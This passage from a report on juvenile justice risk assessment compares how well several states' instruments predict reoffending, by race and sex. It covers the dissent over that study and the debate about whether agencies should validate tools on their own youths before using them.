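| Arizona courts (three formulas) | 7,589 | 79% | 13%, 22%, 29% | 54% | 0.62 |
| Florida, probation (PACT) | 27,369 | 68% | 30%, 44%, 52% | 15% | 0.59 and 0.63 |
| Florida, institutions (PACT) | 11,154 | 68% | 29%, 40%, 47% | 71% | 0.58 and 0.52 |
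| Arizona institutions (own scale) | 1,265 | 56% | 31%, 45%, 47% | 25% | 0.59 |
| Nebraska, probation (YLS/CMI) | 1,077 | 39% | 18%, 23%, 25% | 6% | 0.55 |
| Nebraska, institutions (YLS/CMI) | 597 | 73% | 10%, 18%, 17% | 64% | 0.54 |
| Arkansas (YLS/CMI) | 119 | 68% | 0%, 14%, 0% | 19% | 0.40 |

Florida has two AUCs, the first for PACT's criminal history score and the second for its social history score. The Arkansas figures mean very little because only 13 of the 119 youths returned to custody, all from the moderate level, and the sample had just six low-risk youths. An AUC of 0.40 is worse than chance, but 13 cases are too few to show that higher scores on the tool go with lower risk.

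### Virginia, Nebraska and Oregon

In Virginia, high-risk youths reoffended at nearly four times the rate of low-risk ones, and each level had a reasonable share of the caseload, so a probation office could use the levels to plan its visits. In Nebraska's probation office, reoffending rates ranged only from 18% to 25% across the levels. Staff rated two thirds of the youths moderate and only 68 youths high, so few that the seven-point gap between the high and low levels could be due to chance. An officer there who used the levels to decide which youths got extra visits was choosing little better than at random.

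Nebraska had already tried to fix this by lowering its cut-off for high risk from 23 points to 16. Baird and colleagues tried other cut-offs, including one set that put a quarter of the youths at each level, but none helped because the items themselves predicted reoffending poorly. The strongest predictor among the 42, three or more prior convictions, had a correlation of only 0.08 with reoffending.

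Both results have limits as evidence about the tool. Virginia was still introducing its instrument, so most of its probationers had no score yet. Staff assessed some youths in the sample as late as 90 days into probation, and a few may already have reoffended by then. An earlier study of the same instrument in New York had found a difference of only 3.8 percentage points between moderate- and high-risk youths. Baird and colleagues suspected that recent training had made Virginia's staff unusually careful. In Nebraska's probation office, staff agreed with one another on 79% of the risk levels but with the expert on only 39%. Either the staff or the expert consistently scored the form wrongly, and in either case the office may not have been using the tool as its developers intended.

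Oregon's AUC of 0.70 was the highest in the study, although only 11% of its youths had a new court finding. The AUC measures only how well the scores rank youths, so a low base rate does not lower it, but it does affect what the risk levels mean. In Oregon, only 23% of the high-risk youths had a new finding. Solano County's scale for boys had almost the same AUC, yet 19% of its low-risk boys reoffended.

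Part of this contrast comes from differences in local practice. Solano County kept most low-risk youths off formal probation, which raised the rate among those who remained. Oregon's courts seem to have made fewer findings for similar behaviour, since the state's rate of new referrals was much closer to the rates in other jurisdictions. When the researchers counted referrals instead of findings, Oregon's rates were 18%, 34% and 48%.

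### Where staff disagreed

The most reliable items were facts such as age at first contact with the system and number of past offences. Staff disagreed most about disruptive behaviour at school, positive friendships, parental supervision and whether a youth thought about consequences. They also tended to disagree more on forms with five possible answers per item than on yes-or-no forms.

Some of the confusion came from the design of the forms. The YLS/CMI had separate boxes for "occasional drug use" and "chronic drug use", and staff were supposed to tick both for a chronic user. Staff forgot to do this on 12% of the forms for Nebraska's institutions and on half of those in Arkansas. Most teenagers would get a point on another item, which applied to any youth who "could make better use of time".

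Georgia's 92% agreement overstates how reliably staff scored its tool, because about two thirds of the points came from two facts that the researchers had filled in automatically, age at first court finding and number of earlier findings. On the rest of the form, staff agreement was below 75% on 35 of the 56 items tested. Oregon's result is harder to explain, because its staff matched the expert on only 62% of the risk levels, yet its tool had the highest AUC. Videotaped interviews may be a poor substitute for knowing a youth, or Oregon's experts may have scored differently from everyone else. The reliability figures are therefore more useful for identifying items that confuse people than for ranking the nine tools.

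### Results by race and sex

The three tools that separated risk levels best also had fairly similar AUCs across racial groups. The percentages here are rates of new court findings.

| Agency | Group | AUC | Low | Moderate | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oregon | White | 0.70 | 4.6% | 13.3% | 22.0% |
| Oregon | Black | 0.71 | 5.4% | 17.2% | 28.5% |
| Oregon | Hispanic | 0.67 | 5.8% | 16.5% | 22.4% |
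| Virginia | White | 0.68 | 8.2% | 23.9% | 34.6% |
| Virginia | Black | 0.66 | 17.5% | 31.9% | 50.8% |
| Solano County, boys | White | 0.70 | 20.9% | 37.0% | 61.5% |
| Solano County, boys | Black | 0.65 | 13.6% | 53.1% | 64.0% |
| Solano County, boys | Hispanic | 0.67 | 25.0% | 51.0% | 65.4% |

Even when an instrument had similar AUCs for Black and white youths, their reoffending rates at the same risk level could differ. In Virginia, low-risk Black youths reoffended at twice the rate of low-risk white youths, and moderate-risk Black youths at nearly the rate of high-risk white youths. The gaps were worse among youths leaving Florida's institutions, where low-risk Black youths reoffended at a higher rate (34.5%) than moderate-risk white youths (32.9%), and moderate-risk Black youths at a higher rate (48.0%) than white youths at the highest risk level (44.7%).

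The tool predicted poorly in Nebraska's probation office. Its AUC was 0.58 for white youths, 0.51 for Hispanic youths and 0.48 for Black youths, so it did no better than chance for the last two groups. Baird and colleagues note that the records of Hispanic youths often lacked earlier offences, which may explain part of that group's result.

Girls were again rated too high relative to boys, as in Alameda County and Washington. In Arizona's courts, high-risk girls and moderate-risk boys both reoffended at a rate of about 24%. Virginia's developers had tried to prevent this by setting the high-risk cutoff at 53 points for girls and 39 for boys. Even so, 21% of high-risk girls had a new finding, compared with 24% of moderate-risk girls and 28% of moderate-risk boys. Only about 50 girls were rated high-risk, so the reversal among girls may be due to chance. Oregon's form, which used the same levels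 for both sexes, did better with girls (AUC 0.74) than with boys (0.69).

### Does equal prediction make a score fair?

Later work mostly supports the view that juvenile tools can predict about equally well across racial groups. *A Review of the Validity of Juvenile Risk Assessment Across Race/Ethnicity* (2018) concludes that they generally do so, inside and outside the United States, though they could be improved for ethnic minorities. Some of the studies it covers did not report results by race. *Risk Based Services Reoffending and Rethinking Service Approaches* (2025), a brief on youths in several states, found that some factors predicted violent reoffending more strongly than others, regardless of race or sex. Behaviour problems and family circumstances were the strongest predictors across the states. Items of this kind did better there than in Nebraska, although the brief measured violence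 after supervision had ended rather than any new court finding.

A score that predicts equally well for two groups can still be unequal by other measures of fairness. Oregon's form ranked Black and white youths by risk equally well. But calculations from the published shares and rates show that, among youths who did not reoffend, staff had rated about 18% of Black youths and 13% of white youths high-risk. High-risk Black youths also reoffended more often than high-risk white youths (28.5% against 22.0%), so by that measure the label was, if anything, harder on white youths. Raising the cut-off for Black youths would reduce the gap in high-risk ratings among youths who did not reoffend, but would widen the gap in reoffending rates among those rated high-risk.

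This conflict comes from arithmetic, not from anything peculiar to Oregon. In the formula used earlier for the Bronx, *h* is the share of reoffenders whom a tool flags, *f* the share of non-reoffenders it flags, and *b* the base rate. If *v* is the share of flagged youths who reoffend, the formula becomes *f* = *hb*(1 − *v*) ÷ (*v*(1 − *b*)). Suppose that in each of two groups a tool flags half of the reoffenders, and half of the youths it flags reoffend. If the base rate is 20% in one group and 40% in the other, the tool will flag 12.5% of the non-reoffenders in the first group and 33% in the second. No choice of cut-offs can make *h*, *f* and *v* all equal across the groups unless the base rates are equal or the tool is perfect.

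Researchers disagree about which inequality counts as bias. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) cites Megan Stevenson's 2018 statement that most researchers do not measure racial bias by comparing false positive rates, and a 2016 article by Julia Angwin and Jeff Larson of the news organisation ProPublica, whose headline calls bias in criminal risk scores "mathematically inevitable". An agency has to decide which error matters more for the decision it is making. If a "high" label leads only to an extra visit, the agency may care most that the label carries the same chance of reoffending in every group. The share of youths in each group who would not reoffend but still get the label becomes much harder to ignore when the label leads to a locked placement.

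Neither measure would detect bias in the indicators, which is also a problem. *Community Context and Risk Assessment* (2025) describes the concern that juvenile tools build in inequality by relying on indicators shaped by racial disadvantage. Child Trends' *Recommendations for Addressing Racial Bias in Risk and Needs Assessment* (2020) lists school, friends and earlier contact with the justice system among the usual indicators. If police patrol one neighbourhood more closely than another, its young people will have longer records and therefore higher scores. They will also be caught more often after the assessment, which makes the scores look accurate.

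The length of the follow-up may matter too. *Fairness Is More Than Algorithms* (2025) tested whether adult COMPAS scores fully accounted for racial differences in reoffending. Within each risk group, it found no racial gap over short periods, but its results suggest that circumstances outside the score, possibly housing and work, contribute to a gap later, particularly among low-risk defendants. The same may not hold for teenagers, but the finding is a reason not to base a claim of fairness on the 12 months that most juvenile studies cover.

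### Scales rebuilt from local data

Baird and colleagues suspected that the longer tools included too many items with little connection to reoffending. To test this, they built simple scales from each agency's existing data, except in Arkansas and Florida's institutions. They picked the items most closely related to new court findings and gave most of them one point each. Georgia's new form for boys had nine items, including age at first court finding, earlier arrests, failed classes, suspensions and conflicts with teachers.

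The researchers held back some of the cases for Florida's probationers, Georgia's boys and the youths in Arizona's courts, and tested the new scale on those cases. For the other groups, they tested it on the same youths they had used to build it.

| Agency | Existing tool: reoffended, low to high | Rebuilt scale: reoffended, low to high | AUC, existing | AUC, rebuilt | Held-out test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
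| Florida, boys on probation | 31%, 45%, 50%, 57% | 20%, 34%, 51% | 0.60 and 0.62 | 0.66 | Yes |
| Georgia, boys | 29%, 49%, 48% | 17%, 37%, 49% | 0.64 | 0.67 | Yes |
| Arizona courts | 13%, 22%, 29% | 13%, 24%, 38% | 0.62 | 0.63 | Yes |
| Virginia, boys | 14%, 28%, 45% | 11%, 30%, 51% | 0.67 | 0.71 | No |
| Nebraska, probation | 18%, 23%, 25% | 13%, 22%, 37% | 0.55 | 0.61 | No |
| Nebraska, institutions | 10%, 18%, 17% | 6%, 14%, 29% | 0.54 | 0.66 | No |
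| Arizona institutions | 31%, 45%, 47% | 18%, 38%, 61% | 0.59 | 0.69 | No |

The new scale for girls on probation in Florida also passed a test on held-out data, with an AUC of 0.66. Rebuilding the instruments brought no real improvement in Oregon or for boys in Solano County.

The largest gains, in the last two rows, are the least trustworthy because shrinkage would probably remove part of them. The held-out gains are smaller. Officers act on the risk levels, so these results can be compared by calculating the AUC from the levels alone. It rises from 0.59 to 0.63 for boys on probation in Florida and from 0.59 to 0.65 for boys in Georgia, but only from 0.59 to 0.60 in Arizona's courts. The wider gap in Arizona comes mostly from the cut-offs, since the old formulas put 54% of the youths at the high level and the new scale put only 16% there.

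Georgia's instrument needed only partial rebuilding. Its existing cut-offs had classed 88% of probationers as low risk and 1% as high risk. Moving the cut-offs without changing any items produced low, moderate and high groups with rates of 23%, 36% and 47%. Using only two items, age at first court finding and number of earlier findings, produced rates of 22%, 35% and 49%. The other 150 or so items, including how often a youth went to the cinema or spent time at a shopping mall, had contributed almost nothing to the risk level, although staff might still use some of them to plan treatment.

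The researchers also tried Solano County's scale for boys in Florida and Georgia, estimating each boy's score from items on the existing forms. This test was not in the original plan, but it is informative because the scale's items and points came from other places. Among boys on probation in Florida, the rates ran from 21% at the lowest of four levels to 58% at the highest, while PACT's ran from about 31% to 57%. The scale also split PACT's low-risk group, which held two thirds of the boys, into smaller groups with different rates. In Georgia, it did about as well as the existing tool with its improved cut-offs.

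### The dissent

Jennifer Skeem, a psychologist at the University of California, Irvine, wrote the dissent with fellow board members Edward Latessa, David Robinson, Claus Tjaden and Robert Barnoski, who had validated Washington's assessment. They welcomed the data but thought Baird and colleagues had drawn the wrong lessons from it.

Their first objection was that the study could not separate a tool from the way an agency used it. A good form scored by poorly trained staff might give the same results as a bad form scored by careful staff. Their main example was the YLS/CMI. Staff in Nebraska's probation office scored it more consistently than staff in Arkansas did, and many earlier studies had found that it predicted better than it did in either state. This is a strong objection to treating the table as a ranking of products. Nebraska, however, needed to know whether its own scores worked,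 and the study found that they did not.

They also argued that the AUC was the best way to compare tools across sites, because base rates ranged from 11% to 51% and the AUC does not depend on them. Baird and colleagues relied mainly on the separation between levels, backed by a statistic called the Dispersion Index for Risk. To calculate the index, one takes the odds of reoffending at each level and in the whole group, finds the difference between their logarithms, squares it and weights it by the share of youths at that level. The index is the square root of the sum:

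DIFR = √ Σ (*n*ᵢ/*N*) × [ln(*P*/(1 − *P*)) − ln(*p*ᵢ/(1 − *p*ᵢ))]²

Here *P* is the base rate, *p*ᵢ the rate at one level, and *n*ᵢ/*N* that level's share of the youths. If every level had the same rate, the index would be 0. It was 0.15 for Nebraska's probation office and 0.68 for Virginia. Because the index uses ratios of odds, it can be high where reoffending is rare. It was 0.71 for Oregon and 0.68 for Solano County's boys, although the gap between the low and high levels was 18 percentage points in Oregon and 46 in Solano County. Baird and colleagues acknowledge this weakness.

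In their third objection, the dissenters concluded that short tools could predict as well as long ones, but not better. Virginia's 32-item screening form and Solano County's ten-item scale had the same AUC, 0.68, and the best tool in the study had about 30 items. By the dissenters' count, the rebuilt scales had raised the AUC on held-out cases by an average of only 0.02, and the researchers had never checked whether the differences were statistically significant.

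The dissenters had support from adult research. A review by Min Yang, Stephen Wong and Jeremy Coid (2010) had compared nine instruments across 28 studies and found AUCs between 0.65 and 0.71, too close together to choose between them. Daryl Kroner and colleagues (2005) had made new tools by drawing items from four instruments at random out of a coffee can, and these tools predicted as well as the originals. The dissenters suggested that a few good items achieve most of the possible accuracy and further items add little. If so, an agency can choose a tool for other reasons, such as whether it helps staff to plan treatment.

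The dissenters considered it an open question whether longer tools help with treatment. In their view, it was not enough that the extra items did not make prediction worse. The best test would be a randomised trial of whether treatment changed a factor on the form and whether that change reduced reoffending. They recommended research of this kind and conceded that practice was already far ahead of it.

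### Support and reply

Two other board members, James Howell and Aron Shlonsky, sided with NCCD and called the work a "landmark study". They thought many states had adopted long, burdensome forms that tried to measure risk and treatment needs together and measured neither well. They pointed out that insurers price car insurance from accident records, without giving drivers a psychological test. They wanted a short risk scale, rescored when a youth reoffended, and a separate assessment of needs, repeated at least every 30 days. They credited tools of this kind in North Carolina with helping to cut admissions to secure institutions by two thirds within a decade. Such a large fall must have had other causes as well, and they gave no evidence to show how much the tools contributed.

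In their reply, Baird and colleagues denied that a tool with a similar AUC needed only new cut-offs to produce equally useful levels. Cut-offs had made a large difference in one agency, Georgia. PACT had been validated several times in Florida, but no one had found levels as distinct as those of the rebuilt scale. The dissenters had complained, with some reason, that the researchers changed items and cut-offs at the same time, which makes it hard to know how much each contributed. The held-out results suggest that both sides were partly right, because better items helped in Florida, while in Arizona the new scale mostly changed the cut-offs.

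The two measures are more useful together than the argument implies. Georgia had a middling AUC but very poor levels, so its scores contained information that the cut-offs wasted. Nebraska's probation office had a poor AUC as well as poor levels, and no choice of cut-offs could fix that. An agency that looked only at its levels could not tell these two problems apart, and it might never notice a problem like Georgia's if it looked only at the AUC.

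The researchers also answered the dissenters' complaint that PACT should have a single AUC, based on the sum of its two scores. Florida's staff look the scores up in a grid instead of adding them. A youth with 5 points for criminal history and 9 for social history is low-risk despite a total of 14, whereas one with 12 and 0 is at moderate-high risk with a total of 12. Adding the scores would test a system that nobody used, although the researchers said the AUC would have been much the same.

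The researchers said they had tried to choose agencies that the developers thought were using the tools well. They had replaced a California agency with Florida on the recommendation of Assessments.com, the company behind PACT. They also argued that a complicated form itself contributes to poor implementation, since it takes more training and leaves more room for mistakes. As for length, they said they were concerned about items that did not predict, however many there were.

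Longer instruments take more staff time and can cost more money, whichever side is right about accuracy. Virginia's assessment took staff an average of 97 minutes, and the one in Arizona's courts took 29. Solano County's scales took under 20 minutes, not counting the accompanying interview questions used to plan supervision. Florida had spent more than $1.2 million on PACT over seven years, besides staff time, while Solano County's scales were free. If short and long tools predict equally well, an agency that wants only a risk level has little reason to use a long one.

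### Who had an interest in the result

Three of the five dissenters disclosed ties to tools in the study. Robinson worked for Orbis Partners, which sold Virginia's instrument. Tjaden had helped develop Georgia's, and Barnoski had worked on the Washington assessment on which both PACT and Virginia's tool were based. Skeem and Latessa said they had no such conflict. Baird and colleagues replied that Latessa had long supported the family of instruments to which the YLS/CMI belongs and was promoting a model of his own in Ohio, but they did not call this a conflict of interest.

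The dissenters said Baird had a conflict too, because he had helped create Solano County's scales, which were among the best performers. NCCD answered that the scales were in the public domain and that it did not market them. But it supplied them as part of a web-based system for planning supervision, for which Solano County paid $7,000 a year. NCCD said there would have been a conflict only if the study had evaluated that system. That view is too narrow, because good results for the scales could help sell the system. NCCD also described Howell and Shlonsky as independent researchers, although Howell had co-edited a 1995 handbook to which Baird contributed a chapter on risk assessment.

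These ties do not make either side wrong, and the two sides agree on most of the numbers. The tests where the researchers had the most freedom deserve the most caution. These are the tests of rebuilt scales without held-out cases and the late addition of NCCD's own scale in Florida and Georgia. Baird, Johnson and Healy's *A Multi-site Comparison of Risk Assessments within the Juvenile Justice System, 2007-2013* (2018) makes the study's data available in a national archive for social research, so other researchers can now repeat these tests. Someone with no financial interest in any of the instruments could check whether the differences in AUC are larger than chance would produce.

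## The dispute over local validation before use

In the summary of the ten-site study, Baird and colleagues complained that "one foundation-funded reform effort" was telling agencies that they did not have to validate an instrument on their own youths if it had already been validated in three agencies or for similar populations.

They did not name the effort, but it was almost certainly Models for Change, a juvenile justice reform programme that the MacArthur Foundation supported in 16 states. Nine months before the ten-site report, the programme published *Risk Assessment in Juvenile Justice* (Vincent, Guy and Grisso, 2012), a guidebook that gave agencies a rule about three jurisdictions.

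Robert Barnoski and David Robinson, who advised on the guidebook, later signed the dissent against NCCD's study. The guidebook's expert panel also included Robert Hoge, who co-wrote the YLS/CMI, and Patrick Bartel, who co-wrote the SAVRY. Vincent and colleagues recommend no particular tool, but they say the YLS/CMI and the SAVRY have the most research behind them.

### Choosing, piloting and monitoring a tool

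The guidebook has eight steps. An agency sets up committees, wins over judges, lawyers and staff, chooses a tool, writes rules for its use, trains staff, runs a pilot, extends the tool to every office, and keeps checking how staff use it.

Vincent and colleagues want a tool to have a manual and items that research has linked to later offending. They also want several studies, some by researchers with no stake in the tool, to show that different staff reach similar scores and that the scores predict reoffending. They concede that many tools in use do not meet all these conditions, and they let agencies consider "promising" tools that meet only some of them.

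They consider a screening tool acceptable if its AUC is between 0.70 and 0.90, and most of the tools in the ten-site study fell below that range. They measure agreement between staff with the intraclass correlation, roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between youths rather than between raters, and accept a minimum of 0.60. Models for Change's *Review of Evidence-Based and Promising Risk/Needs Assessment Tools for Juvenile Justice* is stricter, with a minimum of 0.70 and a preference for 0.90.

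In the pilot, a few counties or officers use the tool for several months. Pairs of staff score the same two or three cases independently, and a survey after three to six months asks everyone what is going wrong. This is a sensible way to find confusing items and unworkable rules. But the pilot is too short to show whether youths rated high-risk reoffend more than others over a year, and staff already use the scores in real cases during the pilot.

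After the pilot, the agency holds refresher training every six months and watches for warning signs. One is that more than 5% to 10% of assessments cannot be completed for lack of information. Another is that staff override the tool's risk level in more than 5% to 10% of cases. Vincent and colleagues suggest breaking down dispositions, placements, services and supervision by risk level. They also suggest tracking reoffending, but they do not list it among the figures to break down by risk level, although only that comparison would show whether the levels predict reoffending.

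### The three-jurisdiction rule

The guidebook's advice on local validation depends on the kind of tool and on where researchers have already tested it.

| The tool | Local validation |
|---|---|
| Uses cut-off scores; validated in at least three jurisdictions with similar youths, a similar setting and a similar definition of reoffending | Not required, but recommended |
| Uses structured professional judgement; validated several times in similar settings | Not required, but recommended |
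| Validated in only one other jurisdiction | Required; avoid the tool unless it is the only option |
| Newly built by the agency | Required; build one only for a very special population |

Baird and colleagues made the rule sound looser than it is. They wrote "or" between three jurisdictions and similar populations, but the rule calls for both, and it still recommends a local test. The three jurisdictions should also differ in racial make-up and preferably in arrest patterns, and the cut-offs should seem to work well in them.

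Vincent and colleagues reason that a tool which has ranked youths correctly in several places will probably do so in the next one, even if its cut-offs are wrong there. An agency can therefore start using the tool and set its own cut-offs once it has the data. They note that researchers would call that second step calibration rather than validation. They also urge agencies to ignore any printed probability of reoffending, because such figures have not held up in new samples.

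The Bronx results support this distinction. The Gluecks' table probably ranked boys about as well there as in Boston, but its printed probabilities were far too high. Officers and judges, however, act on risk levels, which depend on the cut-offs. Until the local study is finished, the agency is relying on cut-offs that are the part of the tool most likely to be wrong.

A tool can also fail to rank youths by risk. Vincent and colleagues give the YLS/CMI as an example of a tool with enough validations, but in Nebraska's probation office it barely separated higher-risk from lower-risk youths, wherever the cut-offs were set. The office could not have discovered this without following local youths.

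The exemption for structured professional judgement is harder to defend. Vincent and colleagues call local validation "irrelevant" to these tools because an assessor decides who is high-risk instead of applying a cut-off score. But assessors in one office may rate half their youths high-risk while assessors in another rate a tenth. An agency can compare these ratings with later offending, just as it can with scores.

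### Reasons to adopt first

While an agency waits for its own validation results, staff still have to decide which young people get a weekly visit and which are placed outside the home. Without a tool, they usually rely on their own judgement. The CSG Justice Center's *Research and Resource Companion for High-Risk Youth and Challenging Cases Bench Cards*, which accompanies reference cards for courts, warns that professional judgement alone "isn't reliable". Formulas have a smaller advantage over judgement in predicting offending than in other fields, but even a score that is only as accurate as judgement could make decisions more consistent.

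A small county may never have enough cases to validate an instrument locally. If it puts 60 youths on probation each year and 30% reoffend, it will have 18 reoffenders a year, spread over three or four risk levels. Strictly requiring local validation before use would leave such a county without an instrument for many years.

Some of the best evidence that prediction can transfer from one jurisdiction to another comes from Baird and colleagues themselves. Solano County's ten-item scale ranked youths in Florida and Georgia at least as well as the tools those states already had. But they had to choose new cut-offs for Georgia, because the state used three risk levels instead of four.

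An assessment may also help staff choose services. Vincent and colleagues cite a study in which 25% of youths reoffended when their services matched the needs identified in their assessment, compared with 75% when the services did not match. The gap is probably too large to be due to matching alone, since youths who got the right services may also have been more cooperative or had simpler problems.

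In another study they cite, intensive supervision reduced reoffending by 20% among higher-risk adults but increased it by 17% among lower-risk ones. This is a good reason to sort people by risk before assigning supervision. The tool also needs to sort them correctly, because a low-risk youth with a high score may be worse off than if nobody had scored him.

### What happened in six probation offices

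The most direct evidence for the guidebook's approach comes from a study, funded by the MacArthur Foundation, of six juvenile probation offices. Researchers interviewed more than 100 officers and administrators and compared decisions made before and after each office adopted a tool. The offices followed most of the steps in the guidebook.

Training staff to fill in the form was not enough to change their decisions. Placement outside the home matched risk level more closely only after the offices also wrote rules for using the score and trained staff in those rules.

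Two of the offices had been removing about half of their youths from home at least once during probation. After they adopted the tool, youths there were about half as likely to be placed outside the home, over a follow-up of up to 13 months. In five of the six offices, placement decisions were now significantly related to risk level, and most high-risk youths still stayed on probation. Five offices also used medium and maximum supervision much less for low-risk youths, and most shifted services towards high-risk youths. Reoffending did not increase.

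In the two offices that had been placing fewer than 20% of their youths, however, youths became more than twice as likely to go into a placement. Before the change, 25 youths (10%) in one of these offices went into placements in their first eight months of probation, and afterwards 22 (20%) did. Vincent and colleagues point out that the number fell, but this is because the later group was much smaller. The percentages imply that it had about 110 youths, compared with about 250 in the earlier group. At the later rate, the earlier group would have had about 50 placements.

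These findings are useful for judging whether a tool changes decisions, which a validation study cannot show, but they are weaker evidence that it improves those decisions. Comparing an office with its own past cannot separate the tool's effect from the effects of other changes, and unusually high or low placement rates tend to move towards the average anyway. The offices also introduced new rules and training with the score. A rule of keeping low-risk youths at home would probably reduce placements even if the score were mediocre.

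The guidebook lists lower reoffending among the possible benefits of risk assessment. In these six offices, the researchers found only that reoffending had not gone up. That is still a good result for the offices that placed far fewer youths outside the home, because they did so with no apparent harm to public safety.

### Reasons to test first

Risk-score cut-offs often fail when an agency borrows them from elsewhere. In Alameda County and Georgia, the original cut-offs rated too many youths low-risk. Adjusting them helped a great deal, but researchers could do this only after tracking local youths over time.

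A local test would also give judges the reoffending rate at each risk level. Vincent and colleagues write that low, moderate and high risk "have no specific meaning in terms of probabilities". A judge who reads "high risk" in a report therefore cannot tell whether 25% or 65% of such youths reoffend, unless the agency has measured the rate.

When an agency borrows a tool, new people will also be scoring it. Vincent and colleagues agree that every agency must check whether its staff score consistently, even when it can skip testing how well the tool predicts. The check also needs to compare staff scores with an expert's. In Nebraska's probation office, staff mostly agreed with one another but not with the expert, and comparing only the officers' scores would have missed the problem.

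Perhaps the most practical reason to validate a tool before use is that agencies find it hard to withdraw one later. By the time results arrive, they have trained staff, bought software and written the risk levels into their rules. Louisiana's youth justice agency used a home-made tool for years, although many probation staff did not find it credible. Even Washington, which had tested its court assessment more thoroughly than most states, used untested tools in its juvenile rehabilitation service. A report to the legislature in May 2020 called their continued use "a major concern". The report led the state's Department of Children, Youth, and Families to examine three of these tools in its *Juvenile Rehabilitation Risk Assessment Validation Study* (2020).

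Withdrawal can be quick. Baird and colleagues report that the two Arizona agencies in their study acted on the results immediately and had introduced changes by the time the report came out. They credit this to each agency maintaining its own instrument. An agency that licenses a commercial tool may have less freedom to change the items.

Baird and colleagues want national standards that would require agencies to test a tool's reliability and validity before and after transferring it. NCCD was less strict earlier, when it advised Virginia about the interim scale. The National District Attorneys Association's *Common Mistakes in Risk Assessment* also argues that a tool is most accurate when researchers have validated it on the state's own population, and that they need to repeat the validation as the population changes.

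### Scoring youths without showing the score

An agency can collect the evidence before anyone uses the score. Staff fill in the form for every youth, but the agency withholds the scores from judges and supervising officers, who make decisions as before. After a year or so, researchers compare the scores with new court findings. Some researchers call this a silent trial, and the guidebook's pilot could easily include one.

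The results must stay hidden from the people making the decisions, which is difficult if the officer who interviews the family also supervises the youth. Vincent and colleagues recommend, for other reasons, that larger offices set up a separate unit of two or three officers who only do assessments. Such a unit could score the youths without sharing the forms.

A silent trial also keeps scores from influencing treatment, which could distort the results. Decisions made without the scores can still distort the results, since a youth in a locked facility has little chance to commit an offence in the community.

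The main drawbacks of local validation are that it takes time and requires many youths. Suppose a tool's true AUC is 0.64, about average for juvenile instruments, and 30% of all youths reoffend. Suppose also that the tool rates a fifth of the youths as high-risk, and 45% of that group reoffend. The table shows roughly the range in which 95% of trial results would fall.

| Youths followed | AUC found in the trial | Reoffending rate found in the high-risk group |
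|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.52 to 0.76 | 23% to 67% |
| 400 | 0.58 to 0.70 | 34% to 56% |
| 1,000 | 0.60 to 0.68 | 38% to 52% |

In a validation sample of 100 youths, an average tool could look nearly worthless or unusually good. A sample of 1,000, the number NCCD recommended for Virginia, would give the agency a fairly clear answer. A department with 1,000 new probationers a year could score them in one year and follow the last of them through the next, but would then have to wait for the courts to decide any new cases. A county with 100 a year would need ten years just to score enough youths. It could instead pool its data with nine other such counties if their courts and police work in similar ways.

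Staff time depends on the form. Virginia's assessment took 97 minutes, so assessing 1,000 youths would take about 1,600 hours, or most of a year's work for one officer. A 20-minute form would take about 330 hours. An agency can save time by scoring closed cases, as Alameda County did, although old files may contain little about a youth's parents and friends.

Delay may also harm or protect youths, depending on the office. If the tool caused all the changes in placement in the six-office study, an office that handles 200 youths a year and places half of them would make about 50 avoidable placements in each year of a silent trial. An office of the same size that places 10% would avoid about 20 extra placements a year. An agency that does not want to wait could use the score immediately to decide how often officers visit, and keep it out of placement decisions until the results are in. The trial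 results would be harder to interpret, but a wrong score would do less damage than if it also guided placement.

### How officers and judges treat the score

Adopting a tool does not mean that people use it. Vincent and colleagues cite a study of 12 courts in four states in which only half of the court professionals regularly used the tools in their decisions. In Maryland, researchers trained staff, involved officials at several levels and monitored the data, yet staff followed the assessment rules only 55% of the time.

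In the six-office study, researchers asked officers and administrators what stood in the way of using the tool.

| Barrier | Before adoption | After 3 months | After 10 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes too long | 40% | 46% | 38% |
| Devalues the probation officer | 21% | 7% | 4% |
| Hard to rate | 7% | 19% | 10% |
| Judges and lawyers not persuaded | 3% | 16% | 15% |

Officers soon stopped worrying that the form would devalue their work, but their doubts about judges and lawyers grew once they used it in real cases and did not fade much with time.

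Vincent and colleagues want officers to be able to override a score because no form covers everything. A youth who says he intends to kill a particular person is high-risk for the time being, whatever his score. The officer should discuss each override with a supervisor or a designated colleague and record the reason. Frequent overrides may mean that staff are ignoring a good tool or that they have noticed problems with a bad one. Louisiana staff made a significant number of overrides with the old home-made tool, which judges also disliked because it produced a risk score but did not identify what a youth needed.

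Judges keep full control over how much weight to give the result. Under the guidebook's rules, the officer's report gives the risk level, the main reasons for it, the youth's needs and strengths, and a recommendation. It leaves out individual item scores because an untrained reader might give too much weight to, say, an old record of violence.

This is a problem for defence lawyers. Vincent and colleagues encourage lawyers to challenge results they think are wrong, and want to train them to ask whether the officer interviewed the parents and checked the school records. But a lawyer who suspects that the officer misjudged a boy's friends or family needs to see how the officer scored those items, which were among the ones staff disagreed on most in the ten-site study.

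### Adoption and the law in 2026

There seems to be no published count of how many states use a juvenile risk tool in 2026, or of how many have validated one on their own youths. The last full scan, by Juvenile Justice GPS, dates from May 2014. It found that 33 states had a single statewide tool in juvenile probation, eight had practices that varied by region or between state and local probation, and nine left the matter to local agencies. Of the 33, 17 had developed or modified their own tool and 16 had bought one. The researchers did not check whether every local office routinely used the state's tool and gave no count of local validations.

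The list gives PACT as the tool in Florida and Washington, but both states have since replaced it. Arizona and Massachusetts were using modified versions of a system from Ohio, and Vincent and colleagues warn that a modified tool usually needs new studies. Some states are still testing their tools. Nebraska's court administration funded *Nebraska Detention Risk Assessment Instrument (RAI) Validation Study* (Hamilton, Hobbs and colleagues, 2025), which examines the form that the state uses in detention decisions.

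The legal requirements also vary. In 2014, most of the statewide systems were based on a statute, an agency policy or both, while Ohio and South Dakota had only a recommendation. Wisconsin's statute requires a risk instrument, and Florida's administrative code names the one officers must use. Vincent and colleagues advise legislatures against naming a tool, because the law would make it harder to switch if a better one became available.

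The *Juvenile probation standards* section of the Colorado Revised Statutes required the state court administrator to set statewide standards for supervision by July 2021, based on each youth's risk of reoffending according to "a validated risk and needs assessment tool". The sentence on the tool does not specify where it must have been validated, so on its own it would seem to allow a tool that researchers had tested only in other states.

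## The 2018 Washington, D.C. ruling against a violence risk assessment

A defence lawyer can ask a judge to examine a risk assessment tool in a single case, even when neither the legislature nor the agency has checked that the tool works. Lawyers in Washington, D.C., did this in early 2018 for a 17-year-old known as T.K., and the judge decided not to rely on the assessment.

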